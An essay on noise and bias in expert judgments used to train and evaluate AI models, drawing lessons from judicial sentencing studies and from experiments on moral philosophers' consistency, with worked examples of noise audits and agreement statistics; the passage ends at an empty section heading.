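# Judicial sentencing disparities and noise in expert ethical feedback

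## Expert ratings as a training signal, and why courts are a useful comparison

In the study of judgment, noise is unwanted variation in judgments that should be the same. The best-known examples come from courts, where the length of a defendant's sentence may depend on which judge gets the case. Researchers have found similar variation among asylum adjudicators, doctors and insurance underwriters.

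The problem now matters to AI developers, who pay doctors, lawyers and philosophers to judge what a model writes, including responses that raise ethical questions, such as a reply to someone who talks of suicide. Developers use those judgments to train or test the model. If two qualified people would judge the same response differently, what the model learns depends partly on who happens to rate it.

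### How a rating becomes a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a language model that already writes passable answers. The model produces two answers to one question, and a rater says which is better. This is a pairwise comparison, and developers collect thousands of them. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and only the gap between two scores matters. In the formulation that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out,

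P(rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If three raters compare the same two answers and split two to one, the best fit for that pair, considered alone, is a gap of about 0.69. A unanimous verdict pushes the gap as wide as the training allows. A split among raters therefore affects the reward model as if the two answers were nearly equal in merit, whatever caused the split.

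In the last step, developers adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. The usual algorithm maximises the expected reward while keeping the model close to its starting point, according to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Some newer methods skip the reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons, but they still depend on the raters' choices.

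Experts often supply a rubric instead, which is a set of written criteria that tell a grader what to score and how. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives each medical question a list of criteria, each with a whole-number point value, and uses a formula to turn the decisions on the criteria into one reward. For example, a hypothetical rubric might award 3 points for telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance and 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and deduct 2 for recommending a drug dose. An answer that does all three earns 3 of a possible 5 points, or 0.6. If a physician had set the deduction at 5, the same answer would have earned 0. Experts can therefore disagree about which criteria belong in a rubric and how much each should weigh, as well as about whether an answer meets them.

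### Where experts supply the judgments

The fullest public account of expert opinion being turned into reward comes from medicine. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Chinese company Ant Group and two universities, had three physicians independently pick the better of two model answers to each of 7,034 health questions. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.47. The researchers treated the majority's pick as correct, so a two-to-one split counted as much as a unanimous vote. A language model then drafted a rubric for each question, one physician proposed revisions, and a second had to approve them. About three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round.

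The team used these rubrics as the reward for training a small open model, and its score on the hard part of HealthBench, a test built from health conversations, rose from 5.2% to 22.9%. Training with the unrevised drafts, which were already based on the physicians' majority picks, raised the score to 21.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on the revisions. On a separate test of medical safety and ethics, the model trained with the unrevised drafts scored 85.3, against 81.7 with the revised rubrics.

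OpenAI works on a larger scale and discloses less. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), including by writing ideal replies to people in distress and rating the safety of the model's replies. The clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. How far this exceeds chance depends on what share of the replies were desirable. If half were, kappa would be roughly 0.42 to 0.54, close to the figure for Ant Group's physicians. If four in five were, two clinicians answering at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time, and kappa would fall between 0.09 and 0.28.

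OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that by June 2026 physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, and that their feedback was being turned into rubrics and evaluation criteria. A month later, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) mentioned "dedicated training" for health answers but described the physicians' rubrics as a way to measure progress. These statements do not specify how much of the physicians' judgment enters the reward and how much is used only to grade the finished model.

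Lawyers and ethicists mainly help test models rather than train them. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, uses 19,356 criteria that 182 legal and finance professionals wrote for 1,100 tasks. Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. But when pairs of experts graded model answers against the criteria, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.589. Although a raw percentage and a kappa are not directly comparable, these results suggest that experts find it easier to accept a colleague's standard than to agree on how to apply it.

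The main example in ethics proper is *MoReBench*, for which Chiu and colleagues (2025) had 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy write 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas. Two experts who graded answers against the criteria reached a high kappa of 0.75. This shows that the criteria are readable, but not that ethicists agree on what matters in a dilemma, because one expert wrote each rubric and a second only reviewed it. The wording of the rubrics also had a large effect on scores. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that 44% of the rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria be general, and that rewriting those rubrics raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. A developer who had used the original rubrics as a reward would have trained a model partly on quirks of phrasing.

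At AI companies, moral experts seem to supply principles more than ratings. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* names philosophers who work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* describes meetings at which religious thinkers helped Anthropic refine the written principles, or "constitution", it uses to train its model Claude. There is little public evidence that ethicists' ratings serve directly as a reward. The clinicians are the closest well-documented case, and many of the answers they judge raise ethical questions.

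### Noise and bias

Kappas around 0.5 mean that much of a single rating is particular to the rater. Separating bias from noise helps explain what harm that does. Bias is error in one direction that remains when many judgments are averaged. On the University of Chicago's Big Brains podcast, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Noise* with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, gave the example of a biased bathroom scale that reads five pounds too heavy every morning. Shooters who all hit the same spot to the right of the target are also biased, while shooters who scatter their shots all over it are noisy.

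The two combine in a simple way:

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose four raters score how harmful an answer is on a scale from 0 to 10, and the correct score is 5. They give it 3, 5, 7 and 9. Their average is 6, so the bias is 1. Their differences from that average are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the squares of these average 5, which is noise². Their errors against the correct score are −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the squares of these average 6, which is bias² plus noise² (1 + 5). This identity always holds because each error is the bias plus the rater's difference from the average. Those differences add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel when the errors are squared and averaged.

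Most of the error here comes from noise. Removing the bias entirely would cut the error from 6 to 5, while halving the raters' distances from their average would cut it to 2.25. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, that he suspects noise is the larger source of error in many real situations, and that people who run organisations rarely know how much of it they have. Executives at one insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same case, but the actual difference was closer to 55%.

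Measuring noise doesn't require knowing the right answer, which matters for ethics. If the correct score in the example had been 8, the bias would have been −2, but noise² would still have been 5. An organisation can measure noise by running a noise audit, in which many deciders independently judge the same cases, and looking at the spread of their judgments.

That spread has three sources, and an audit with repeated judgments can estimate each separately. Level noise is the difference in average strictness between deciders. Pattern noise is the difference in how deciders react to particular cases, beyond their average strictness, as when a generally lenient judge sentences fraud harshly. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times.

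### Frankel's complaint and the evidence from courts

Much of this research goes back to Marvin Frankel, who joined the federal bench in New York in 1965 and had to pass his first sentence within a week or two. Frankel (1986) recalled that nothing in law school had prepared him for it, and that almost none of his colleagues were better prepared. He could give a bank robber anything from 0 to 25 years, and he soon concluded that the sentence depended more on the judge than on the case or the defendant, which struck him as "the antithesis of a system of law".

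In his 1973 book *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order*, Marvin Frankel argued that rules constrained judges less in sentencing than in setting damages for a bent fender or a spoiled shipment of potatoes. Time quoted him as calling judges' sentencing powers "terrifying and intolerable". Roberts and Freiberg (2023), in *Navigating the Uncharted Expanse*, list the three remedies he proposed: a permanent sentencing commission, written guidelines, and meaningful review on appeal. Congress adopted the first two in 1984.

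Frankel thought judges should still consider a defendant's circumstances, so people convicted of the same crime could get different sentences. But he wanted guidelines, not each judge's taste, to determine how much each circumstance counted. Similarly, a developer wants a panel of raters to notice that a user is fifteen years old, but doesn't want the importance of that fact to depend on which rater reviews the case.

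Frankel offered testimony, and measurement came later. Courts suit measurement well. Judges are trained professionals whose decisions affect people's liberty, so ignorance and indifference are poor explanations for their disagreements. They also work from written law, so comparing their sentences tests how much agreement a text can produce by itself. Many courts also assign cases at random. If two judges each receive several hundred cases this way, they get roughly the same mix of crimes and defendants, so a large gap between their average sentences has to come from the judges. Few datasets of expert ratings allow that inference, because vendors tend to send work to whoever is qualified and available.

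### Where the comparison is weak

Judges today apply a statute, give reasons in public and can face an appeal, whereas raters follow a client's instructions, sometimes without knowing who the client is. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on contract raters from 凤凰网, describes Katya, a writer who had to install monitoring software before she could start, never learned whose model she was training, and lost the project within days. The contrast is smaller for the period Frankel described, when American judges held "unguided and unreviewable discretion" within broad limits, according to the encyclopedia entry *Sentencing*. Ant Group's physicians worked under closer checks than Frankel did as a judge, because a colleague had to approve their revisions.

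The documented expert projects pay by the hour, although raters have a reputation for doing piecework, which would reward haste. Ant Group's physicians receive $24 an hour, and *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes advertisements offering attorneys as much as $400. Experts paid by the hour may still work quickly. Lyu and colleagues count 632.2 hours of physician time for their 7,034 examples, or less than five and a half minutes each.

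The form of the judgment matters more than the pay. A prison sentence is a number of months, so a severe judge has a noticeably higher average. In a pairwise comparison, a rater who thinks both answers are poor still has to prefer one, and harshness that applies equally to both doesn't affect the choice. Level noise, the kind that is easiest to see in court records, is therefore largely absent from pairwise data, while pattern noise and occasion noise remain. Level noise returns with rubrics, because a strict grader can decide more often that an answer fails a criterion. Court findings about severe and lenient judges are thus more relevant to rubric grading and numerical scores than to comparisons.

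Noise also does different harm in sentencing than in expert rating. Sunstein objects to noise on two grounds, that it is unfair to the people judged and that its mistakes add up. In court, one defendant bears the full effect of one judge's severity. A model's answer has no claim to equal treatment, so only the second objection applies to rating, where the mistakes affect the people who later use the model. Developers can also pool many ratings before they affect anyone, which a single trial judge cannot do.

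Neither field has a set of known correct answers to check judgments against. Auditors can measure the spread among judges or ethicists, but someone still has to decide whether that spread is unwanted. Kahneman reserves the word "noise" for cases where an organisation means to speak with one voice, and says that nobody should want all film reviewers to be identical. For courts, the principle of equality before the law largely settles the matter, but ethicists have no equivalent principle that they all accept. If one ethicist consistently gives more weight to a patient's autonomy and another to the patient's welfare, their ratings will differ for reasons that both can defend, and a developer who treats the difference as noise implicitly takes a side. Kahneman complains that judges regard their own sense of justice as the proper measuring instrument. An ethicist could make a better case for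 relying on a considered moval view, since no legislature has set the standard that ethicists are supposed to apply.

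## Measuring disagreement by giving every expert the same cases

Judges sentence different defendants in their ordinary work, so anyone comparing their records has to show that the judges differ and not just the cases. A noise audit avoids this problem by giving every judge the same files. Marvin Frankel chaired the group that planned an early audit, a year after his book appeared.

### Fifty judges and twenty defendants

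In 1974 the federal trial judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed to sentence defendants on paper. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Partridge and Eldridge mailed them five presentence reports a week for six weeks. A presentence report is the file on the crime and the offender that a probation officer prepares for the judge. Twenty of the thirty reports came from real and fairly ordinary cases, with names and places changed. Fifty judges took part, and each passed about as many sentences as in half a year of normal work.

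In the first case, which involved extortion and racketeering, the median sentence was 10 years in prison and a $50,000 fine. One judge gave 20 years and a $65,000 fine, and another gave 3 years. Twelve judges gave 15 years or more, and twelve others gave 8 years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. They still disagreed about this in 12 cases after Partridge and Eldridge set aside the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each.

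Parole would have reduced some of this disparity. In the first case, the earliest possible release ranged from 1 year to 6 years and 8 months, which is narrower than the range of stated sentences. But parole does not keep a defendant out of prison when another judge would have given probation.

The 32 more experienced judges, who had joined the bench by August 1968, gave widely different sentences in the same cases, and their sentences did not differ consistently from those of newer colleagues. Regular discussion did not produce a common approach either. Judges in the Eastern District of New York routinely consulted two colleagues before sentencing, and all ten who took part had done so for at least two years. When they sentenced alone for the experiment, their sentences also varied widely.

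The most useful result for anyone running a panel is that few judges were consistently strict or lenient, so removing the extreme judges would have done little to reduce the disagreement. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges by severity in each of 13 cases and then averaged each judge's ranks. Twenty-nine of the 50 judges averaged within three places of the middle, yet 26 of those 29 had been among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another. Only two judges were consistently severe and one consistently lenient.

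### A national survey

*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) extended the method to the whole country. In late 1979 interviewers visited 264 federal judges and asked each to sentence 16 imaginary offenders. Each offender was described by seven facts, including the crime (bank robbery or fraud), age, criminal record and the sum of money involved. The main analysis covers 208 of the judges, who gave an average prison term of 7 years. According to Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise'*, two randomly chosen judges differed on the same case by more than 3.5 years on average, about half the average sentence.

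The interviewers also asked the judges what they wanted to achieve with some of their sentences, such as deterring others or rehabilitating the offender. A majority named the same main goal in only four of the 16 cases. Judges who wanted to keep an offender away from the public tended to give longer terms than those who hoped to rehabilitate the same offender. But the judges named their goals after choosing the sentence, so some may have been explaining a decision they had made for other reasons.

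### The "cheap talk" objection

The criminologist Andrzej Uhl doubts that busy judges pay much attention to hypothetical cases. A judge who spends five minutes on a short description loses nothing by answering carelessly. Researchers may then mistake these careless answers, which Uhl calls "cheap talk", for disagreement.

Partridge and Eldridge had already considered a version of this objection. They weren't very worried that the judges never met the defendants, because a good or bad impression would often move everyone's sentence the same way. They were more concerned that nothing was at stake, since a judge inclined to be tough may be tougher when no real family suffers. As a check, they looked only at experienced judges and at eight kinds of crime that nearly all of them knew well, and found that the sentences varied about as much.

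Uhl and Pickett's *Noise in judicial decision-making* (2025) offers a better test. It examines the sentences that 232 judicial candidates gave during a 390-minute exam in Poland. All of them worked from the same court file of over 100 pages and had to justify their decision at length. Their careers depended on the result, so they had strong reason to read carefully.

The Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, reports how the candidates punished the same offender:

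| Sentence | Share of candidates |
|---|---|
| Suspended prison term | 54% |
| Community service | 30% |
| Prison | 9% |
| Fine | 5% |

On these figures, two candidates chosen at random would pick the same type of punishment only about 39% of the time. Candidates who chose the same type often disagreed on the amount. Prison terms ranged from a few months to several years, and the largest fines were many times the smallest.

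This makes it hard to attribute the disagreement in the earlier audits to inattention or missing detail. But the exam candidates were at the start of their careers, and years of sentencing might have brought them closer together, although the Second Circuit results give little reason to expect it. They were also writing for examiners, so some may have chosen the sentence that was easiest to defend over the one they would impose in court. And each candidate sentenced only one offender, whereas researchers need several cases per person to tell whether a harsh candidate is harsh in general, is harsh on this particular crime or was harsher than usual that day.

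### Separating level noise from pattern noise

Suppose three raters score how harmful four model answers are, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Rater | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Case average | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

System noise is the total spread of the raters around the average for each case. In case 1 the distances from the average are 1, 0 and −1, and in case 2 they are 1, −2 and 1. Cases 3 and 4 repeat those two patterns. The squares of all 12 distances add up to 16, so system noise² is 16/12, or 1.33.

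Each distance has two parts. The first, L, is the rater's general strictness, measured as the rater's own average minus the overall average of 4. L is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, so level noise², the average of the squares, is 2/3, or 0.67. The second part, P, is the distance minus L. P is always 0 for A, who is exactly one point above the average every time. P is 1, −1, 1, −1 for B and −1, 1, −1, 1 for C. The squares of the 12 values add up to 8, so pattern noise² is 8/12, also 0.67.

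The two parts always add up to the total, for the same reason that bias² and noise² add up to the mean squared error. L is the same for a given rater in every case, and that rater's values of P add up to zero across the cases, so the cross terms cancel and

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

The split matters because the two kinds of noise need different remedies. An organiser could remove the level noise by subtracting a point from all of A's scores and adding a point to all of B's, but this would not change the pattern noise. C's average equals the panel's, so a check on averages would flag A and B but miss C, who contributes as much pattern noise as B.

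### What the 208 judges' data show

Clancy and colleagues published enough detail to apply the same split to their survey. They divided the variation in the judges' decisions into three parts:

| Decision | Differences between cases | Judges' general severity | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
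| Size of fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

The second column is level noise². Clancy and colleagues describe the interactions as mostly judges' differing reactions to particular facts, with some interplay among the facts themselves. For prison terms, however, their figures imply 15 independent comparisons between cases, the maximum for 16 cases. The first column must therefore already include any interplay among the facts, so the whole 34% is pattern noise.

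Dividing the underlying sums for prison terms by the 3,328 sentences (208 × 16) gives a level noise² of about 7.2 and a pattern noise² of about 11.4, in squared years. The square roots are 2.7 years of level noise and 3.4 years of pattern noise. Adding the squares and taking the root gives 4.3 years of system noise. Pattern noise accounts for roughly 61% of system noise², which fits both the view of Kahneman and his co-authors that it is usually the largest source and the shifting ranks in the Second Circuit.

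BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes supporting evidence from real court panels in Norway, Brazil and the United States, where several judges decide the same case. The researcher tested the common assumption that a judge who is stricter than a colleague on average is stricter in every case, and found violations at rates of up to 50%.

The survey figure for pattern noise includes some occasion noise, because each judge saw each case only once. Still, much of it can't be random. If the judges had reacted at random, each characteristic of the cases would have accounted for about 2.3% of the variation (34% divided by 15). Differences in how judges responded to the type of crime accounted for 11.7%, about five times as much. Compared with their colleagues, some judges evidently took robbery much more seriously than fraud.

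The table also shows that the facts of the case influenced the judges' prison terms but hardly affected the periods of supervision that the same judges set for the same offenders. Similarly, a panel may agree reasonably well on how harmful an answer is but poorly on how empathetic it is, so an audit has to cover each scale that the developer plans to use.

### Running an audit of a rating panel

The first step is to choose cases from the material that the panel will rate, in roughly the same mix of easy and hard items. Partridge and Eldridge listed the most common crimes in the circuit, added a few white-collar offences that the committee wanted, and asked probation offices for cases that would not strike a judge as unusual. They kept the judges on the planning committee out of the final selection and never sent a judge a case that judge had sentenced in court. An AI developer can copy both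 precautions by excluding the raters from item selection and checking that no rater has seen an item before.

The number of raters limits what an audit can establish, however many cases it contains. If raters' average strictness follows a bell curve, an estimate of level noise² from n raters has a relative standard error of at least about √(2/(n − 1)), which is 47% for ten raters and 20% for fifty. With three raters, as in the worked table, the standard error is as large as the estimate, so a small panel can show that raters disagree but not precisely why.

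Raters must work alone, from the same information and instructions. In 2005, the US agency that regulates trucking safety brought together investigators from across the country, who independently set fines for the same cases (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021, *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*). The agency had noticed that companies were paying different fines for identical violations, depending on the region and the investigator. If the investigators had discussed the cases first, the audit would have measured how well they could reach a compromise.

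Raters should also be able to answer that they need more information. Some Second Circuit judges did so. Partridge and Eldridge left those responses out of the rankings, which is one reason the number of ranked sentences varied from 39 to 49 per case. For a developer, these responses are worth counting because an item that many experts refuse to score probably lacks an important fact.

The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* recommends keeping raters anonymous because the audit is meant to assess the organisation, not its members. Giving each rater a code preserves anonymity while letting the organiser calculate level noise and pattern noise separately. Without codes, the organiser can calculate only the total.

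#### Repeating some items

To isolate occasion noise, the organiser gives each rater some items twice, far enough apart that the rater is unlikely to remember the first score. Doherty and his co-authors describe a study of university salaries in which 42 faculty members assigned salaries to 175 profiles, 25 of which were repeats.

Half the average squared difference between the first and second scores estimates occasion noise². (The half is there because both scores vary, which doubles the variance of the difference.) Suppose raters move by one point on half of the repeated items and stay put on the rest. The average squared difference is then 0.5, and occasion noise² is 0.25. Because

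pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²,

a panel with a pattern noise² of 0.67 would have about 0.42 left over as stable differences between raters.

Inconsistent raters also disagree with each other more, even if they share the same standards. Doherty and colleagues give an approximate formula for the correlation between two people's judgments:

agreement ≈ G × R₁ × R₂.

G is the similarity of the two people's policies (the weights they give to different facts), and R₁ and R₂ measure how consistently each person applies their own policy. In one study, 16 managers at an insurance company judged the same 200 job applicants, and their consistency ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. If two managers had identical policies and a consistency of 0.70 each, their judgments would have a correlation of 0.49. A developer who saw that figure might conclude that the managers held different views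 about hiring, when both had applied the same policy inconsistently.

The managers' scores come from fitting an equation to their judgments, so any reasoning that the equation misses counts as inconsistency. Repeating items avoids this problem. It also helps separate stable differences between experts from day-to-day variation, which is necessary before anyone can examine whether the stable differences should be called "noise". Doherty and his co-authors think these often reflect honest differences of opinion.

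#### Predicting the result

Before anyone sees the results, the people in charge should write down how much disagreement they expect, because they may underestimate it. Executives at the insurance company mentioned earlier expected a gap of about 10%, but the audit found 55%. In that 2015 audit, Kahneman and his co-authors asked 48 underwriters to set premiums for the same risks. To score such an audit, the organiser takes each pair of people and divides the difference between their figures by the average of the two. In an example from Collins, prices of $200 and $400 differ by $200 around an average of $300, or about 67%. Claims adjusters at the same company differed by a median of 43%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 executives in various industries how much they would expect similar experts to differ, the most common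 answer was again 10%, according to a passage from *Noise* quoted by Econlib.

People underestimate disagreement partly because they rarely see it. Uhl points out that the harshest judge in a district may not know it, since each judge assumes that the others sentence the same way. Writing down a prediction beforehand makes it harder for managers to see a large gap and decide that they had expected it. That is also a good time to decide how much disagreement would be too much.

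The percentage measure suits money and prison terms but not most rating scales, because it depends on where the scale starts. Scores of 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 differ by 67%. On a scale from 0 to 6, the same two judgments would be 1 and 3, which differ by 100%. For ratings, it's better to report the average gap in points. In the worked table, two randomly chosen raters differ by an average of 1.67 points on the same case.

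### How ICC and kappa can mislead

Most published datasets summarise agreement in a single coefficient. For numerical scores, this is usually the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in the ratings that reflects real differences between the items:

ICC = case variance / (case variance + system noise²).

In the worked table, the case averages of 4, 5, 2 and 5 have a variance of 1.5, so the ICC is 1.5 / (1.5 + 1.33), or 0.53. Statistical software gives a lower figure, 0.44, because it corrects for the noise in averages from so few raters. Another version of the ICC ignores differences in raters' general strictness and gives 0.54 after the same correction. The version that counts those differences is the right one if raw scores will serve as rewards, since items scored by a harsh rater would then get lower rewards. The version that ignores them is reasonable if the developer first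 adjusts for each rater's average. Anyone publishing a dataset should say which version they used.

The ICC depends on the choice of items as much as on the raters. Suppose the system noise² is 1.33. If nearly all the answers are equally good and the case variance is only 0.1, the ICC is 0.07. If the organiser instead mixes excellent answers with very poor ones, so that the case variance is 12, the ICC is 0.90, even though the raters are no better.

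Clancy and colleagues built the cases in their survey of federal judges from extremes, such as no criminal record versus 12 arrests and 4 convictions, or less than $1,000 versus more than $100,000. Differences between cases accounted for 45% of the variation in prison terms, a share that would likely have been smaller with a more ordinary mix of offenders.

Kappa, the usual measure for verdicts such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", has a similar weakness, already visible in the estimates for OpenAI's clinicians. Its formula is

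kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two clinicians check 100 replies and agree on 90. They both accept 45 and both reject 45, and each accepts five of the other ten that the other clinician rejects. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is 0.80. Now suppose nearly all the replies are good, so the clinicians both accept 88, both reject 2, and split the other ten the same way. They still agree on 90, but two people who each accepted 93% of replies at random would agree 87% of the time, so kappa is only 0.23.

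The low figure reflects real disagreement about which replies to reject. Of the 12 replies that at least one clinician rejected, both rejected only two. The clinicians are doing well if the panel's job is to confirm that most replies are fine, but 0.23 is a fairer description of its performance than 90% if its job is to catch the rare dangerous reply. A dataset should therefore include the full table of verdicts, or at least separate agreement figures for acceptable and unacceptable items.

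Pairwise comparisons largely avoid this problem when the two answers appear in random order, because each position then wins about half the time and chance agreement stays near 50%. But when two answers are equally good, raters have to guess, and kappa falls towards zero even though neither choice would do harm. Letting raters declare a tie, or asking them how much better the preferred answer is, helps distinguish these pairs from the ones on which experts firmly disagree.

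## How consistent experts in ethics are

Judges gave dissimilar sentences despite their legal training and years on the bench. Training in ethics might produce more consistent judgments, because moral philosophers learn to state a principle, test it against cases and notice when two of their own judgments conflict. Researchers have tested this mainly by changing a morally irrelevant detail, such as the order of two questions, and seeing whether philosophers' answers change.

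### Philosophers and the trolley problem

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave moral puzzles to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. Nearly all the philosophers had PhDs, and 104 of them were professors who specialised in ethics.

Each participant read two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone acts. In the Switch version, a bystander can divert the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the Push version, the bystander must push a hiker in front of the boxcar. Half the participants read a variant of Push called Drop, in which the bystander pulls a lever that drops the victim in front of the boxcar. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7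 (extremely bad), and the researchers counted how many gave both actions the same rating.

Whether two actions are morally equivalent can't depend on which one a person reads about first. Yet only 24% of participants rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, compared with 45% when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. Most of the change was in the ratings of Switch, which averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed one of the other two.

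These percentages combine philosophers with everyone else, but the order effect was not significantly smaller among philosophers. Among the ethics professors, 26% rated the two actions the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The comparison included only 99 ethics professors, and the difference between them and the other philosophers could be due to chance. The results therefore don't show that specialising in ethics makes people less consistent, but they also give no evidence that it helps.

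A second puzzle tested the effect of wording. Some participants read that a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Program A will save 200 of them, while Program B has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving no one. Other participants read about the same programs described by how many people would die. Among philosophers, 32% chose Program B when the programs were described by how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when they were described by how many would die. Among the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

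These figures also suggest roughly how often philosophers disagree with each other. Two philosophers drawn at random would choose different programs about 38% of the time even if they read the same wording, and about 60% of the time if they read different wordings.

Raters in a rating project usually all see the same text, because the model wrote it, so a framing effect would push them in the same direction. That makes it a bias, not noise. Raters might prefer one of two answers with the same content because it mentions the lives saved, and checking how well they agreed with each other would not reveal the problem.

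#### Reflection and stated principles

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to think about arguments on both sides, other variants of each case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others (a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49) and were less likely to treat the two trolley cases as equivalent. But the order of the cases and the wording of the programs affected both groups equally. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they knew the puzzles well, were experts on them or had held a stable opinion beforehand.

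Philosophers' views on a general principle were steadier. After the puzzles, the participants considered the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to kill one person as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Among philosophers, 59% endorsed it after reading Switch first and 62% after reading Switch second. The 16-point gap that the same researchers had found in an experiment published in 2012 did not reappear.

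Another principle was less stable. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32% said that it is morally better to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way than at a distance, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. So asking ethicists for principles instead of ratings, as some AI companies seem to do, may reduce the influence of irrelevant details but won't necessarily remove it. It also won't produce agreement, since about four in ten philosophers did not endorse the doctrine of double effect in either order.

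### Objections to the experiments

Some of these shifts may be reasonable. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, the sure option is better in the first wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in the first scenario a person read as in the second. But participants' choices were closer to an even split in the second scenario, after they had seen the opposite wording.

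In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini objects to the use of famous cases in the 2012 experiment and a similar one by other researchers. Many philosophers have taught the trolley problem or published on it. When surveyed about it again, they would sensibly repeat the answer they reached years ago, and a remembered answer, even a poor one, should not depend on which question came first. Some philosophers' answers shifted anyway, but Rini doubts that a lack of expertise is the best explanation. They may never have formed a settled view, for example, and so had to improvise. Improvised answers are no threat to philosophy if philosophers build their theories on more considered judgments.

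The 2015 experiment is evidence against part of this objection, because philosophers who reported a stable opinion shifted about as much as the rest. But these self-reports are weak evidence, since few professionals like to call their own opinions unstable. Rini is also right that the averages hide differences between people. She estimates that the order of the cases in the 2012 experiment changed the verdict on double effect for 42% of philosophers and 34% of ethics specialists, so a majority of each group was unaffected.

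The objection gives little reason to expect consistent ratings of AI answers. Raters have usually never seen the answer before, so they have no earlier verdict to remember. If people's judgments shift when they have to improvise, they should shift more when they rate AI answers than when they take a survey about trolley problems.

Rini also distinguishes between experts who have better intuitions than other people and experts who have ordinary intuitions but use them better. She cites the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted moral theory to rest only on judgments that are confident and stable over time. A philosopher who is skilled at using intuitions notices when a first reaction is shaky and sets it aside. If a rating form requires a score for every item, raters cannot do this, and their shaky reactions count as much as their firm ones.

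#### A broader set of biases

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. Across the five scenarios combined, framing changed both groups' answers. The effect looked somewhat smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the individual scenarios, only the "saved" and "die" wording had a significant effect on philosophers by the usual test. This was the best known of the five effects, so familiarity evidently gave philosophers little protection.

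Philosophers did better on a less familiar case. A man named Carl sees a shark heading for five swimmers. He can draw it away by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman in its path. Participants said how far they agreed that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" either the five swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed. The ending affected laypeople's answers but had no significant effect on philosophers' answers. Wiegmann has acknowledged that this advantage would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests, although he expects it to replicate.

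Horvath and Wiegmann point out that nobody could have predicted without experiments which biases philosophers would resist. A developer who hires ethicists therefore can't tell whether they have a particular bias without testing them on the kind of material they will rate.

### What ethical expertise might consist of

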